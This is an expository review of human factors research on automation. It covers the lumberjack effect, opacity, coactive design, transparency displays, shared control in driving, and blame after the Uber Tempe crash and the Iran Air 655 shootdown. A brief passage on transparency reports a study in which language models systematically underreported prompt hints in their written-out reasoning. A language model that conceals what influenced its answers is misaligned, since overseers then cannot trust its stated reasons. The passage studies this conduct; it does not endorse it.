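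The disagreement over what had failed turned into a wider argument about how to define automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, used three aviation incidents to argue that researchers often define it too narrowly. From an operator's point of view, automation can fail while every part of it works as designed, for instance because a faulty sensor feeds it false readings. In the nuclear experiment, the computer system was intact, but the crew lost its help because the valve had not closed and the system could not go on to the next step of the procedure.

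In a commentary the same year, Endsley agreed that such failures are realistic but shared Wickens and colleagues' other objections. She added that a stuck valve would hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario, and that people working through a checklist with nothing else to do are unlikely to lose track of it. She also noted that the crews answered the awareness questionnaire at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened.

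In their rejoinder, Jamieson and Skraaning said that the crews had faced several problems at once, and that some never found the solution with the block valve. This shows the task was hard, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about surprise. A crew that expects a valve to stick may still struggle to deal with it. A crew taking over after months of quiet operation also has to notice that something is wrong.

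Endsley argued more broadly that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic. Automation usually works, and people often correct it when it fails, so she reasoned that a few experiments without the effect cannot refute it. She also cited Gawron's review of 26 aviation accidents and incidents, 58% of which, by her count, involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that anyone who predicts the effect for complex work has to demonstrate it there.

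They are right about the burden of proof. The accidents show that experienced pilots can lose track of an automated aircraft, but not that they would have done better with less automation. A claim about probability also needs some result that would count against it. But one experiment that did not find the effect is weak evidence that experts are immune, especially since it measured only part of what the claim covers.

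### Evidence from pilots and later experiments

Some of the best support from expert work is not included in the −0.337, because Onnasch and colleagues counted only complete breakdowns as failures for that measure. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had airline pilots in a simulator use systems that helped them deal with ice on the aircraft. One system told them whether the ice was on the wings or the tail. Another also recommended what to do. The recommendation matters because the right response to one kind of icing can be wrong for the other.

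Both systems helped pilots make more correct decisions when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no help, and the drop was larger for the system that recommended an action. The pilots were professionals in a realistic simulator, and their results fit the lumberjack effect. But students in the space-capsule experiment did not follow wrong advice more often when they had more automation, so the effect may depend on the kind of advice or on how much time people have to check it.

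A more recent test gave mixed results. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, it detected the conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the other six, which the students had to catch.

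Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. Their workload was slightly lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or routine conflict detection. The experiment therefore supports one part of the lumberjack effect, slower recovery, but did not test the trade-off with routine performance.

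The students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when they had recently felt busier than usual. This complicates researchers' common assumption that more automation harms recovery by leaving people with too little to do. Too little work may still be a problem over a long shift, but in this task overload seems to have been the greater danger.

Experiments like this could exaggerate the effect or understate it. Students with a few hours of training have less knowledge to fall back on than a controller with years of practice, which could make them recover worse. But automation that misses one conflict in five gives people good reason to stay alert. Shayne Loft, one of the researchers, has noted elsewhere that people often miss an automated system's first failure but detect later ones better. Most experiments include several failures in one session, whereas the supervisor of a nearly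 perfect machine may see only one in a career.

For tasks that people can learn in a few hours, there is good evidence that more automation improves routine performance, and moderate evidence that it makes recovery slower or worse once the machine acts on people's behalf. For expert work, there is too little evidence for a general rule either way. The pilots showed something like the predicted pattern, but the controllers and the nuclear crews did not. Control room designers should treat the lumberjack effect as a risk to test for with trained crews, including trials in which the automation stops or gives wrong advice.

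### When more automation pays

Even a designer who was sure of the effect would still have to decide whether the routine benefit was worth the cost. Suppose a chemical plant can install either a program that recommends valve settings or one that also applies them. Each time the program works, applying the settings automatically brings a gain of *G* over recommending them. Each time it fails, automatic control costs an extra *F*, because operators who have been less involved handle the failure worse. If both programs fail with probability *p* in each operation, automatic control pays on average when

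(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *F*

which is the same as

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *F*)

With *G* at 1 and *F* at 10,000, the break-even probability is 1 in 10,001. If the program fails once in 20,000 operations, automatic control gains about 0.5 per operation. If it fails once in 5,000, the plant loses about 1 per operation, even though the program works 99.98% of the time.

*F* is only the additional harm from more automation. If a failure would destroy a pump under either program, *F* does not include the loss of the pump. A severe failure is therefore an argument against more automation only if people could have prevented or limited the damage by being more closely involved.

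Designers rarely know *p*. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 operations, they would need to see about 30,000 operations in a row without a failure. At ten operations a day, that would take more than eight years. The program and the plant would have to stay the same during that time, because a software update or a new raw material may change the failure rate. Designers can instead estimate *p* by adding up the probabilities of known faults, but that leaves out the faults nobody has thought of.

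The two programs may also fail at different rates. One that selects an action has to work out what is happening and then weigh the possible consequences. A medical program might diagnose a patient correctly but recommend an operation the patient would refuse, because the patient gives more weight to the risks of surgery than the program does. If automatic control fails more often, the calculation above overstates how well it performs.

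*F* is harder still to estimate. It is the increase in the chance that operators mishandle a failure, multiplied by the loss if they do. If the loss is 1,000,000 and automatic control raises the chance of mishandling from 5% to 6%, *F* is 10,000. If the chance rises to 10% instead, *F* is 50,000, and the break-even probability falls to about one in 50,000. A designer would have to know which increase is closer to the truth, but cannot learn this from the meta-analysis, where both would count simply as worse performance.

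Measurements in seconds are more useful, but they apply only to the task studied. A delay of 12.1 seconds does no harm if the aircraft are several minutes apart, but might be fatal if they are ten seconds apart. To estimate *F* for a new plant, designers would need data on how trained operators handle failures under that plant's conditions. In a 1985 article, Harold Price wrote, "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will." Jamieson and Skraaning quoted him more than thirty years later and thought he had been right.

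Designers can still use the calculation to find how large *F* would have to be to change their decision. After about 3,000 operations without a failure, they can be 95% confident that *p* is below one in 1,000. Automatic control is then worthwhile as long as *F* is less than about 1,000 times *G*. An office printer would easily meet that condition, since a failure costs little more than a service call. For a valve that keeps a reactor from overheating, *F* could be millions of times *G*, and 3,000 operations without a failure would barely help the designers decide whether to let the program control it. They could wait for more evidence, leave the decision with the operators, or try to make *F* smaller, for example with displays that help people follow what the program is doing.

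## How a more independent machine can be a worse teammate, and designs that respond

An operator who orders every valve movement in a chemical plant knows which valves are moving. If the controller starts to choose the movements itself, the operator gives fewer orders. But even if the controller's choices are sound, the operator can't see them, and may send a maintenance worker to a pipe just as the controller fills it.

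Researchers call this problem *opacity*, meaning that team members cannot see, understand or predict what a machine is doing. It can grow as a machine needs less instruction, because people who give an instruction know what should happen next. When the machine makes the choice, its partner has to anticipate it or find out some other way. Opacity is the remaining problem in the corner of Bradshaw and colleagues' square where a machine is both able and free to act alone.

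### A partner that makes no mistakes

To separate opacity from machine error, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, paired 24 students with a software agent that always did its task correctly. In the computer game Blocks World for Teams, the student and the agent each moved a figure around nine rooms containing coloured blocks, and together they had to deliver blocks in a set order of colours. They could not see each other, and saw only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent kept a perfect record of where it had been, but its only message to the student was that it had finished a task.

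Each student played once at each of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the student ordered | What the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single steps, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined steps, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a particular colour | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieving the whole goal, with one command | Which room to search, which colour to handle, and whether to search or deliver |

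As the agent's level of autonomy rose, the students gave it fewer commands and found it less demanding to work with. They also felt less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next. Both trends were much too strong to be due to chance.

The effect on speed was less clear. Average completion time improved at first and then worsened, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from game to game, while a typical coordination error might waste 30 seconds. For 83% of the students, the most independent agent did not produce the fastest game. If the level of independence made no difference, each of the four levels would be fastest for about a quarter of the students, so the expected figure would be about 75%, which is only two students fewer.

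The errors are better evidence. The student and the agent carried blocks of the same colour almost only at level 4, and each time one of them was wasting effort. The agent also blocked the student from entering a room far more often at that level. The students lost ten blocks in all by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them out of order, five at level 4 and three at level 1, which is too few to support much. The agent spent less time waiting for commands as its autonomy rose, yet the teams did about the same amount of work, so a manager who measured only how busy the agent was would have picked level 4.

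When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose the one with the level 3 agent and 17% chose the one with the level 4 agent. Most also preferred to play with the level 3 agent again. One student described it as "automatic, but still have control". Another thought it was the cleverest, although the level 4 agent could do more.

Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out almost all communication. They conceded that this might seem extreme for such a simple task, but pointed out that many real systems are just as opaque. The experiment shows that independence without communication causes coordination errors. It did not include a level 4 agent that announced which colour it was fetching, and this message might have prevented most of the duplicated work.

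The kind of choice the agent makes also matters. At level 3 the agent chose which room to search, which seldom affected what the student should do next. At level 4 it chose the colour, which affected the student's next move every time. Before automating any decision, designers can check whether someone else's next action depends on it.

### Endsley's ironies of AI

The Blocks World agent followed a short list of rules that the students could have learned. Many newer systems have no such list. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley extended Bainbridge's argument to AI systems that learn patterns from data. One of her five ironies is that AI is "still not that intelligent". The other four describe what happens as it improves:

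- The more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less people can understand it. Even its developers may not know which features of a situation it responds to, and users who have learned its habits may have to start again after an update.
- The more capable it is, the worse people compensate for its shortcomings. People who realise they have lost track of events usually slow down and gather information, but they are bad at realising it. Endsley's own analysis of 37 studies found very little relation between how aware people felt and how aware they were.
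- The more intelligent it is, the harder it is to find its limits and biases and to decide when to use it. People also tend to start from its recommendation and look for evidence that fits, which adds their bias to the machine's.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it. A fluent answer can omit the sources, dates and conflicting evidence that people normally use to judge a claim.

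In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% said Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% said they had become more complacent. Both effects could occur in the same driver. Endsley suggests that awareness becomes more variable, because a driver with less to do sometimes looks around more and sometimes daydreams. Drivers who cannot tell these states apart do not know when to compensate by paying more attention.

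She draws on studies of older automation as well as AI, and does not measure whether understanding falls as a given system improves. The four are therefore well-founded hypotheses about AI, but the strength of each effect is unknown.

### Whether AI is "still not that intelligent"

Endsley wrote that truly intelligent AI would have to perform well in situations outside its training, recognise the limits of its own abilities, cope with noisy data, and predict events by applying general knowledge to new circumstances. In her view, systems such as ChatGPT could only rephrase the information they held and predict which words were likely to come next.

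AI systems can now find answers that no existing text contains. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which paired a language model with a program that tested its suggestions, found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid in which no three lie on a line. AI systems have since solved harder problems that mathematicians had left open. They have also become better at prediction. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on most measures up to ten days ahead. Because GraphCast is specialised, its success is weaker evidence about how AI systems handle unfamiliar situations.

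AI systems are not very dependable at judging their own work. FunSearch needed a separate program to reject its language model's bad suggestions, and most work has no such automatic test. When developers use a language model as the judge instead, it tends to favour its own output.

Endsley's first irony was a reasonable caution in 2023, but it is now wrong as a general statement. The narrower claim that a system can find new results and still misjudge ordinary work remains true. The original wording also appears in *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society slide about systems whose failures have serious consequences. There it refers to situations that a system has not learned to handle, a claim that is easier to defend.

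Uneven ability makes the other four ironies more pressing. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best AI agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of real freelance projects. A client could assume that agent's work was bad, but if an agent succeeded on half of its projects, the client would have to work out which ones were good.

### Designing for mutual dependence

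Johnson and his colleagues developed a method called *coactive design*, in which engineers plan how a machine will work with people while planning what it can do alone. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) defines the three properties they aim for. *Observability* means people and machines can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge. *Predictability* means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them. *Directability* means each can influence what the other does. In Blocks World, the agent could have displayed the colour it was carrying, fetched colours in a fixed order and let the student reassign it.

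The designer breaks the work into small tasks and asks who could perform each one and who could help. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) gives a colour code for the answers. A performer may need no help, be less than fully reliable, or manage only part of the task. A supporter could make the work more efficient or more reliable, or may be indispensable. The Fitts list only identifies the better performer, whereas this analysis also records where help would be useful, which the interface must then make possible. The paper's variant converts the colours to points and adds them up for each team member. The totals make members easy to compare but don't show who needs help with what.

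In *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022), the operator of a two-legged robot marks a destination, and the robot's software plans a path for the body and then the individual footsteps. After each stage, the software displays the plan and waits. If the operator rejects the plan, the software makes another. These pauses let the developers catch failures early. Later, the robot can replan continuously as it walks, and the operator can still step in.

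The evidence that coactive design improves teamwork is limited. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that Team IHMC used coactive design to build an operator interface for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, and cites an analysis that credits the method with the team's success. But Johnson worked at the institute behind the team, and a competition cannot show how the team would have done without the method.

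It is also unclear how much of each property a team needs, which *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) listed as an open research question. A robot that waits for approval of every plan is slow, and its operator may develop the approval fatigue common among users of coding agents. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) drew fourteen rules of thumb from earlier research, including some for helping team members detect events and see them from one another's perspective. Designers can use these rules as reminders of what to support, but not to determine how much support is enough.

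Open-ended AI agents create a further problem because the analysis assumes a designer can list the tasks in advance. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) questions whether teammates can still build shared awareness in the usual ways, such as working together and learning from it, when an agent's plans and objectives can change along the way.

### Showing the machine's reasoning and limits

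Transparency is the most common remedy for opacity. Endsley distinguishes explanations, which teach people how a system generally works, from displays that show what it is doing now. Because nobody has time to study an explanation when events move fast, she wants the display to show what the system has detected, how it interprets this, what it predicts will happen, and how well it can handle the situation.

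A good display can make the first failure much less damaging. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used a program that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several rounds of correct advice, the program recommended a manoeuvre that would put an aircraft in conflict with a third one. Half the participants had only the usual view from above, and they did much worse when the advice was wrong. The others also had a side view of the aircraft's heights. Their performance fell far less, and they answered questions about the traffic more accurately.

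Wickens hopes for a "free lunch" because the side view reduced the harm when the program failed, without reducing the benefit of correct advice. But the side view showed the aircraft and the recommended path, not the program's reasons. The controllers may have done better simply because they could see the altitudes they needed to check the advice.

Studies of transparency have mixed results, and understanding a machine better does not always help people do the job better. Endsley cites two reviews that found clear benefits for situation awareness and trust. In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on ships that avoid collisions automatically, transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance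 on average.

The kind of machine may explain part of the difference. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear control room simulator. In two of them, displays showed what individual controllers, interlocks and protective systems were doing, and the crews benefited. In the third, a program carried out the steps of whole procedures, and displays about that program did not bring the same benefits. AI agents are more like the procedure program, since following a plan takes sustained attention, while a crew can see the state of a valve at a glance.

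Experiments with AI agents support the same conclusion. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose improved interface made people faster but hardly more accurate, note that a record of an agent's steps leaves out sources it never opened and information it searched for but did not find. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people checking code ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They needed help recognising that the evidence they had could not support their conclusion. A coding agent might help more by listing the requirements that no test covers than by describing its reasoning at greater length.

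The reasoning a machine displays may also be incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) put hints in language models' prompts and found that the models systematically underreported them when writing out their reasoning. When instructed to report every hint, the models reported hints in 68.2% of cases where there were none, their accuracy dropped by 15.9 percentage points, and they became 23.7 points more likely to be swayed by the hints. Engineers have no way to check a language model's reasons that is as dependable as the position sensor they can connect to a valve display.

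### Sharing the controls

A display works only if somebody looks at it, but a driver's hands are already on the steering wheel, so some engineers use the wheel to convey what the software is doing. In *haptic shared control*, a motor gently turns the wheel toward the path the software has selected. The driver can go along with the force or push against it, and the system stays on either way. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing, in which person and machine do the same task at the same time, from *trading*, in which they do it at different times. A car that steers alone until the driver takes over uses traded control.

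*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is a debate about whether drivers should share the steering with automation or hand it over. Abbink favours sharing as long as the driver remains responsible, because drivers who can feel what the software is about to do should notice its limits and stay ready to act. He cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering left the road.

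De Winter replies that such a badly timed failure is rare, and that sharing control brings little benefit in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with guidance and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could cancel out any gain in safety. Drivers can also find themselves steering against the software when they want to change lanes and it is keeping the car in its lane. He adds that research on how people learn movements suggests physical guidance may itself weaken skill.

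De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. Automation that steered alone avoided every collision when it worked and caused one whenever it steered the wrong way. If it steers the wrong way in 1% of emergencies, it causes 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies. De Winter estimates 55 for shared control with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. These figures are higher because many drivers did not steer correctly even with help.

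One of the two experiments tests automation that fails when the driver could have coped, while the other mostly tests automation that works when the driver cannot cope. Petermeijer therefore proposes traded control for simple surroundings, such as motorways, where the car can give plenty of warning, and shared control where the automation's limits are hard to define and drivers have little time. On a test track, he and his colleagues had a car steer too close to a parked vehicle, and drivers preferred correcting it through the wheel to taking over completely.

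His compromise is sensible but largely untested. Few experiments have compared the two arrangements using the same software. Petermeijer notes that there is little evidence for Abbink's central assumption that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved, and a driver can hold a steering wheel while thinking about something else.

### Machines that watch the person

Another option is to reverse the usual roles, so that the person does the task and the machine monitors for mistakes. Boredom does not affect sensors, and the person stays in practice. Automatic emergency braking works this way, and some cars also use cameras to detect when drivers look away from the road. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes simpler safeguards called interlocks, which block an action when it would be dangerous. On a jet airliner, for example, pilots can engage reverse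 thrust only when a sensor in the landing gear detects that the aircraft is on the ground.

Automatic emergency braking avoids much of the complacency that comes from supervising a machine. It may intervene only when a collision is less than about 0.8 seconds away, and Abbink observes that no driver holds down the accelerator and trusts the car to brake. Petermeijer adds that the decision to brake is unusually easy to automate, because the car can readily detect an imminent crash and braking hard is nearly always the best response.

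When decisions are harder, the steering system may intervene when nothing is wrong. De Winter's figure of 10 collisions leaves out this risk because it covers only real emergencies. As a hypothetical example, if the system also swerved without cause 500 times for every 1,000 emergencies, and one in ten of those swerves hit something, there would be 50 more collisions. The total would then be 60, more than his estimate for strong guidance. Guided steering might also make false moves, but a driver could resist many of them.

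Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a machine backup can endanger the people it is meant to protect. Its MCAS software automatically pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed at risk of stalling. In Shneiderman's account, the software depended on a single sensor, and its designers believed it could not fail. The manual did not mention it, and Boeing did not train pilots to override it. MCAS activated in error on flights in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*. The pilots were flying the aircraft themselves, so the problem was hidden automation counteracting them rather than lack of practice or inattention.

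### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman argues that good designs can often have plenty of both automation and human control, and he plots the two on separate axes. He rejects the idea, encouraged by Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that a machine can do more only if people control less.

He illustrates this with four ways to give a hospital patient pain medicine. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine could choose the dose from sensor readings, but sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient decide when to have a dose, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes limits the risk of an overdose. In the design he favours, the patient, who can feel the pain, still squeezes the trigger, while software adjusts the dose to the patient and the illness, and staff at a control centre monitor hundreds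 of pumps.

Shneiderman and Johnson disagree more about how to think of computers than about what to build. Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates, partly because he wants human responsibility to be clear, but he asks for systems that are "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable", which closely resemble the observable, predictable and directable systems of coactive design.

Shneiderman's examples show that automation and control can coexist when people set the goals. Level 3 in Blocks World fits too, since the student chose the colour and the agent did the searching. But someone who can choose a goal can't necessarily take over the work. A lift passenger, another of his examples, picks the floor but could not work the motor and brakes by hand. This does no harm because nobody expects it of a passenger, but an airline does expect a pilot to be able to take over. Shneiderman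 acknowledges that lost skills and fading vigilance remain difficult questions, and that researchers still need objective measures of both his axes. Without those measures, the framework cannot settle a disagreement between two designers about whether a self-driving car gives its owner high control.

### When a remedy enlarges the problem

A more basic objection applies to all of these designs. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the field's standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can each worsen the problem they are meant to solve. They trace this to a habit of comparing people with machines and treating variation in human performance as a defect. Designers plan for *work as imagined*, which always differs from *work as done*, and people adapt to make up the difference. A remedy that restricts adaptation makes this harder,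 while new equipment can give people more to adapt to.

A 1996 study by Cook and Woods examined new monitoring equipment for heart surgery that was supposed to show staff more but also gave them more work. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, they first had to connect and label the sensors, set them to zero and rearrange the display before each operation. They called the result the "normal" screen, though they had to rebuild it every time.

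This is a good warning, especially about transparency displays, but Hollnagel and Dekker support it with argument and selected cases, and do not count how often the remedies succeed. One of their cases even supports better training, since they blame the 737 MAX crashes partly on the insistence that pilots who knew earlier versions needed no further training, and on Boeing's silence about the software. Instruction and a clearer display could have given those pilots the knowledge they lacked. The controllers with a side view also did better because of a design change.

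Hollnagel and Dekker are right that a system cannot function if people may do only what its designers foresaw. They accept that variation must stay within "acceptable limits", but offer no method for setting them. Some limits are easy to justify, since an airline pilot hardly ever gains from being able to reverse the engines in flight. For less obvious limits, they recommend asking the people who do the work what is "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to make the system function. A hospital that had asked its anaesthetists this before ordering more of the monitors could have learned that they were rebuilding the normal screen every day.

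## Who is responsible when the machine decides and a person approves

An anaesthetist who relies on a monitor, or a plant operator who accepts a controller's settings, usually remains accountable for the result. When people did such work by hand, the person with the right to decide normally also weighed the evidence, could change course and took the blame for mistakes. Automation can separate these roles, so that a person keeps the right to decide and the blame but weighs little of the evidence and has little chance to change course.

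### Authority, influence, intervention and liability

Suppose a chemical plant's controller detects rising pressure in a reactor and recommends continuing at lower heat. The operator has *formal authority* if the company's rules let them accept or refuse the recommendation. They have *influence* to the extent that the outcome depends on their own judgement. They have the *ability to intervene* if they can still prevent harm once they notice something is wrong. *Liability* falls on whoever pays, loses a job or goes to court if the reactor bursts.

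A program can gain most of the influence over a decision without reducing the operator's authority. It might display only six of 400 readings, or rank three responses and carry out the first if nobody objects within a minute. The operator is free to choose differently, but can't weigh a reading that isn't on the screen and may not think of a fourth response under pressure. Refusing means finding other evidence and perhaps explaining to a manager why production stopped, while accepting takes one click. Automation bias and approval fatigue reduce the operator's influence further.

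An operator's influence depends on how often they change the outcome when the machine is wrong. The rate of agreement does not measure this, because an operator who accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 may have examined every one. The testers in Anthropic's coding study had full authority to refuse any command, yet most approved a clearly dangerous one.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how, when control is spread out like this, people may hold someone responsible for an accident even though that person had limited control over the automated system. This can happen without anyone intending it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and leaves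 the person closest to it to take the blame.

Elish was questioning the common assurance that keeping a "human in the loop" means human judgement can always override the machine. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* quotes this assurance from an earlier abstract. People who believe it will tend to ask after an accident why the human did not override the machine.

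Applying her concept to a case requires evidence that the person had little control and that they received more blame than that control warranted. An operator who takes all the blame for an accident they could easily have prevented is not a crumple zone.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

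| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as "other", vehicle or bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
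| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Begins to steer |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a new object that was standing still, or as one travelling along the next lane, and did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, and had trained its safety drivers to handle it on a closed course with motorised dummies.

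Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not warn the driver when the delay began. If braking as hard as it was allowed to could not prevent a crash, the system would not brake that hard just to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, against company rules. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

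This counts against calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone. Nobody could have stopped the car in the final second, but she had lost the chance to stop it earlier by looking away. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and long, uneventful drives do make attention fade. But streaming a show, unlike a wandering mind, is a choice, and a driver can be expected not to make it.

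Uber's choices had made the car depend heavily on the operator's attention. It had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The Volvo's automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

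In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. General Motors' Cruise unit used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras facing its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, and it dismissed nine of them, so it had good reason to expect the problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

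The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By law, the NTSB does not determine fault or liability.

Prosecutors dealt with the company and the driver separately. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019). Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that this office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and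 received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* adds that the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, and that Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family.

Elish's concept therefore fits the criminal outcome better than the crash. Vasquez had real control and misused it, so some blame was fair. But the people who removed the backup driver and disabled the backup brakes also had control, and they had months to think instead of seconds. Only Vasquez was convicted of a crime, though Uber still paid a settlement and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there.

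### Iran Air 655 and the computer that was right

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting small Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, computers and displays. In a common retelling, the computer identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it.

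The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contradicts this. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

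The fighter label also came from a person. An operator picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14s and attached it to the airliner. Fogarty thought the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still querying the area around the airfield almost 90 seconds after he selected the departing airliner. After he entered the label, other crew members treated it as established.

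Captain Will Rogers had formal authority and turned the firing key himself, but his influence over the decision depended on what others told him. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the battle with the boats. The officer he relied on for the air picture said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." He trusted them more than the machine, and passed on the reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the screen in front of him, which would have shown it climbing.

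Aegis was still part of the problem. The equipment that queried aircraft did not automatically follow the aircraft the operator had selected. The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so he had to hear it from someone or look at a smaller display. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system "performed as designed", but he also recommended improving the design to show crucial data on the large screens and possibly indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

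Local military instructions were also to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as an "unknown assumed enemy" by default. Crowe believed that even without the F-14 label, the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker, because nothing had proved otherwise. He doubted that the false altitude reports were decisive, but General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation before him, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The recordings can show that the reports were wrong, but not how much they influenced the captain.

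A 1988 article in Time, based on leaked findings, reported that investigators blamed the crew, not the machines. But Fogarty recommended no discipline, and Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crist imposed an administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn, as a memorandum published by the US Department of Defense shows.

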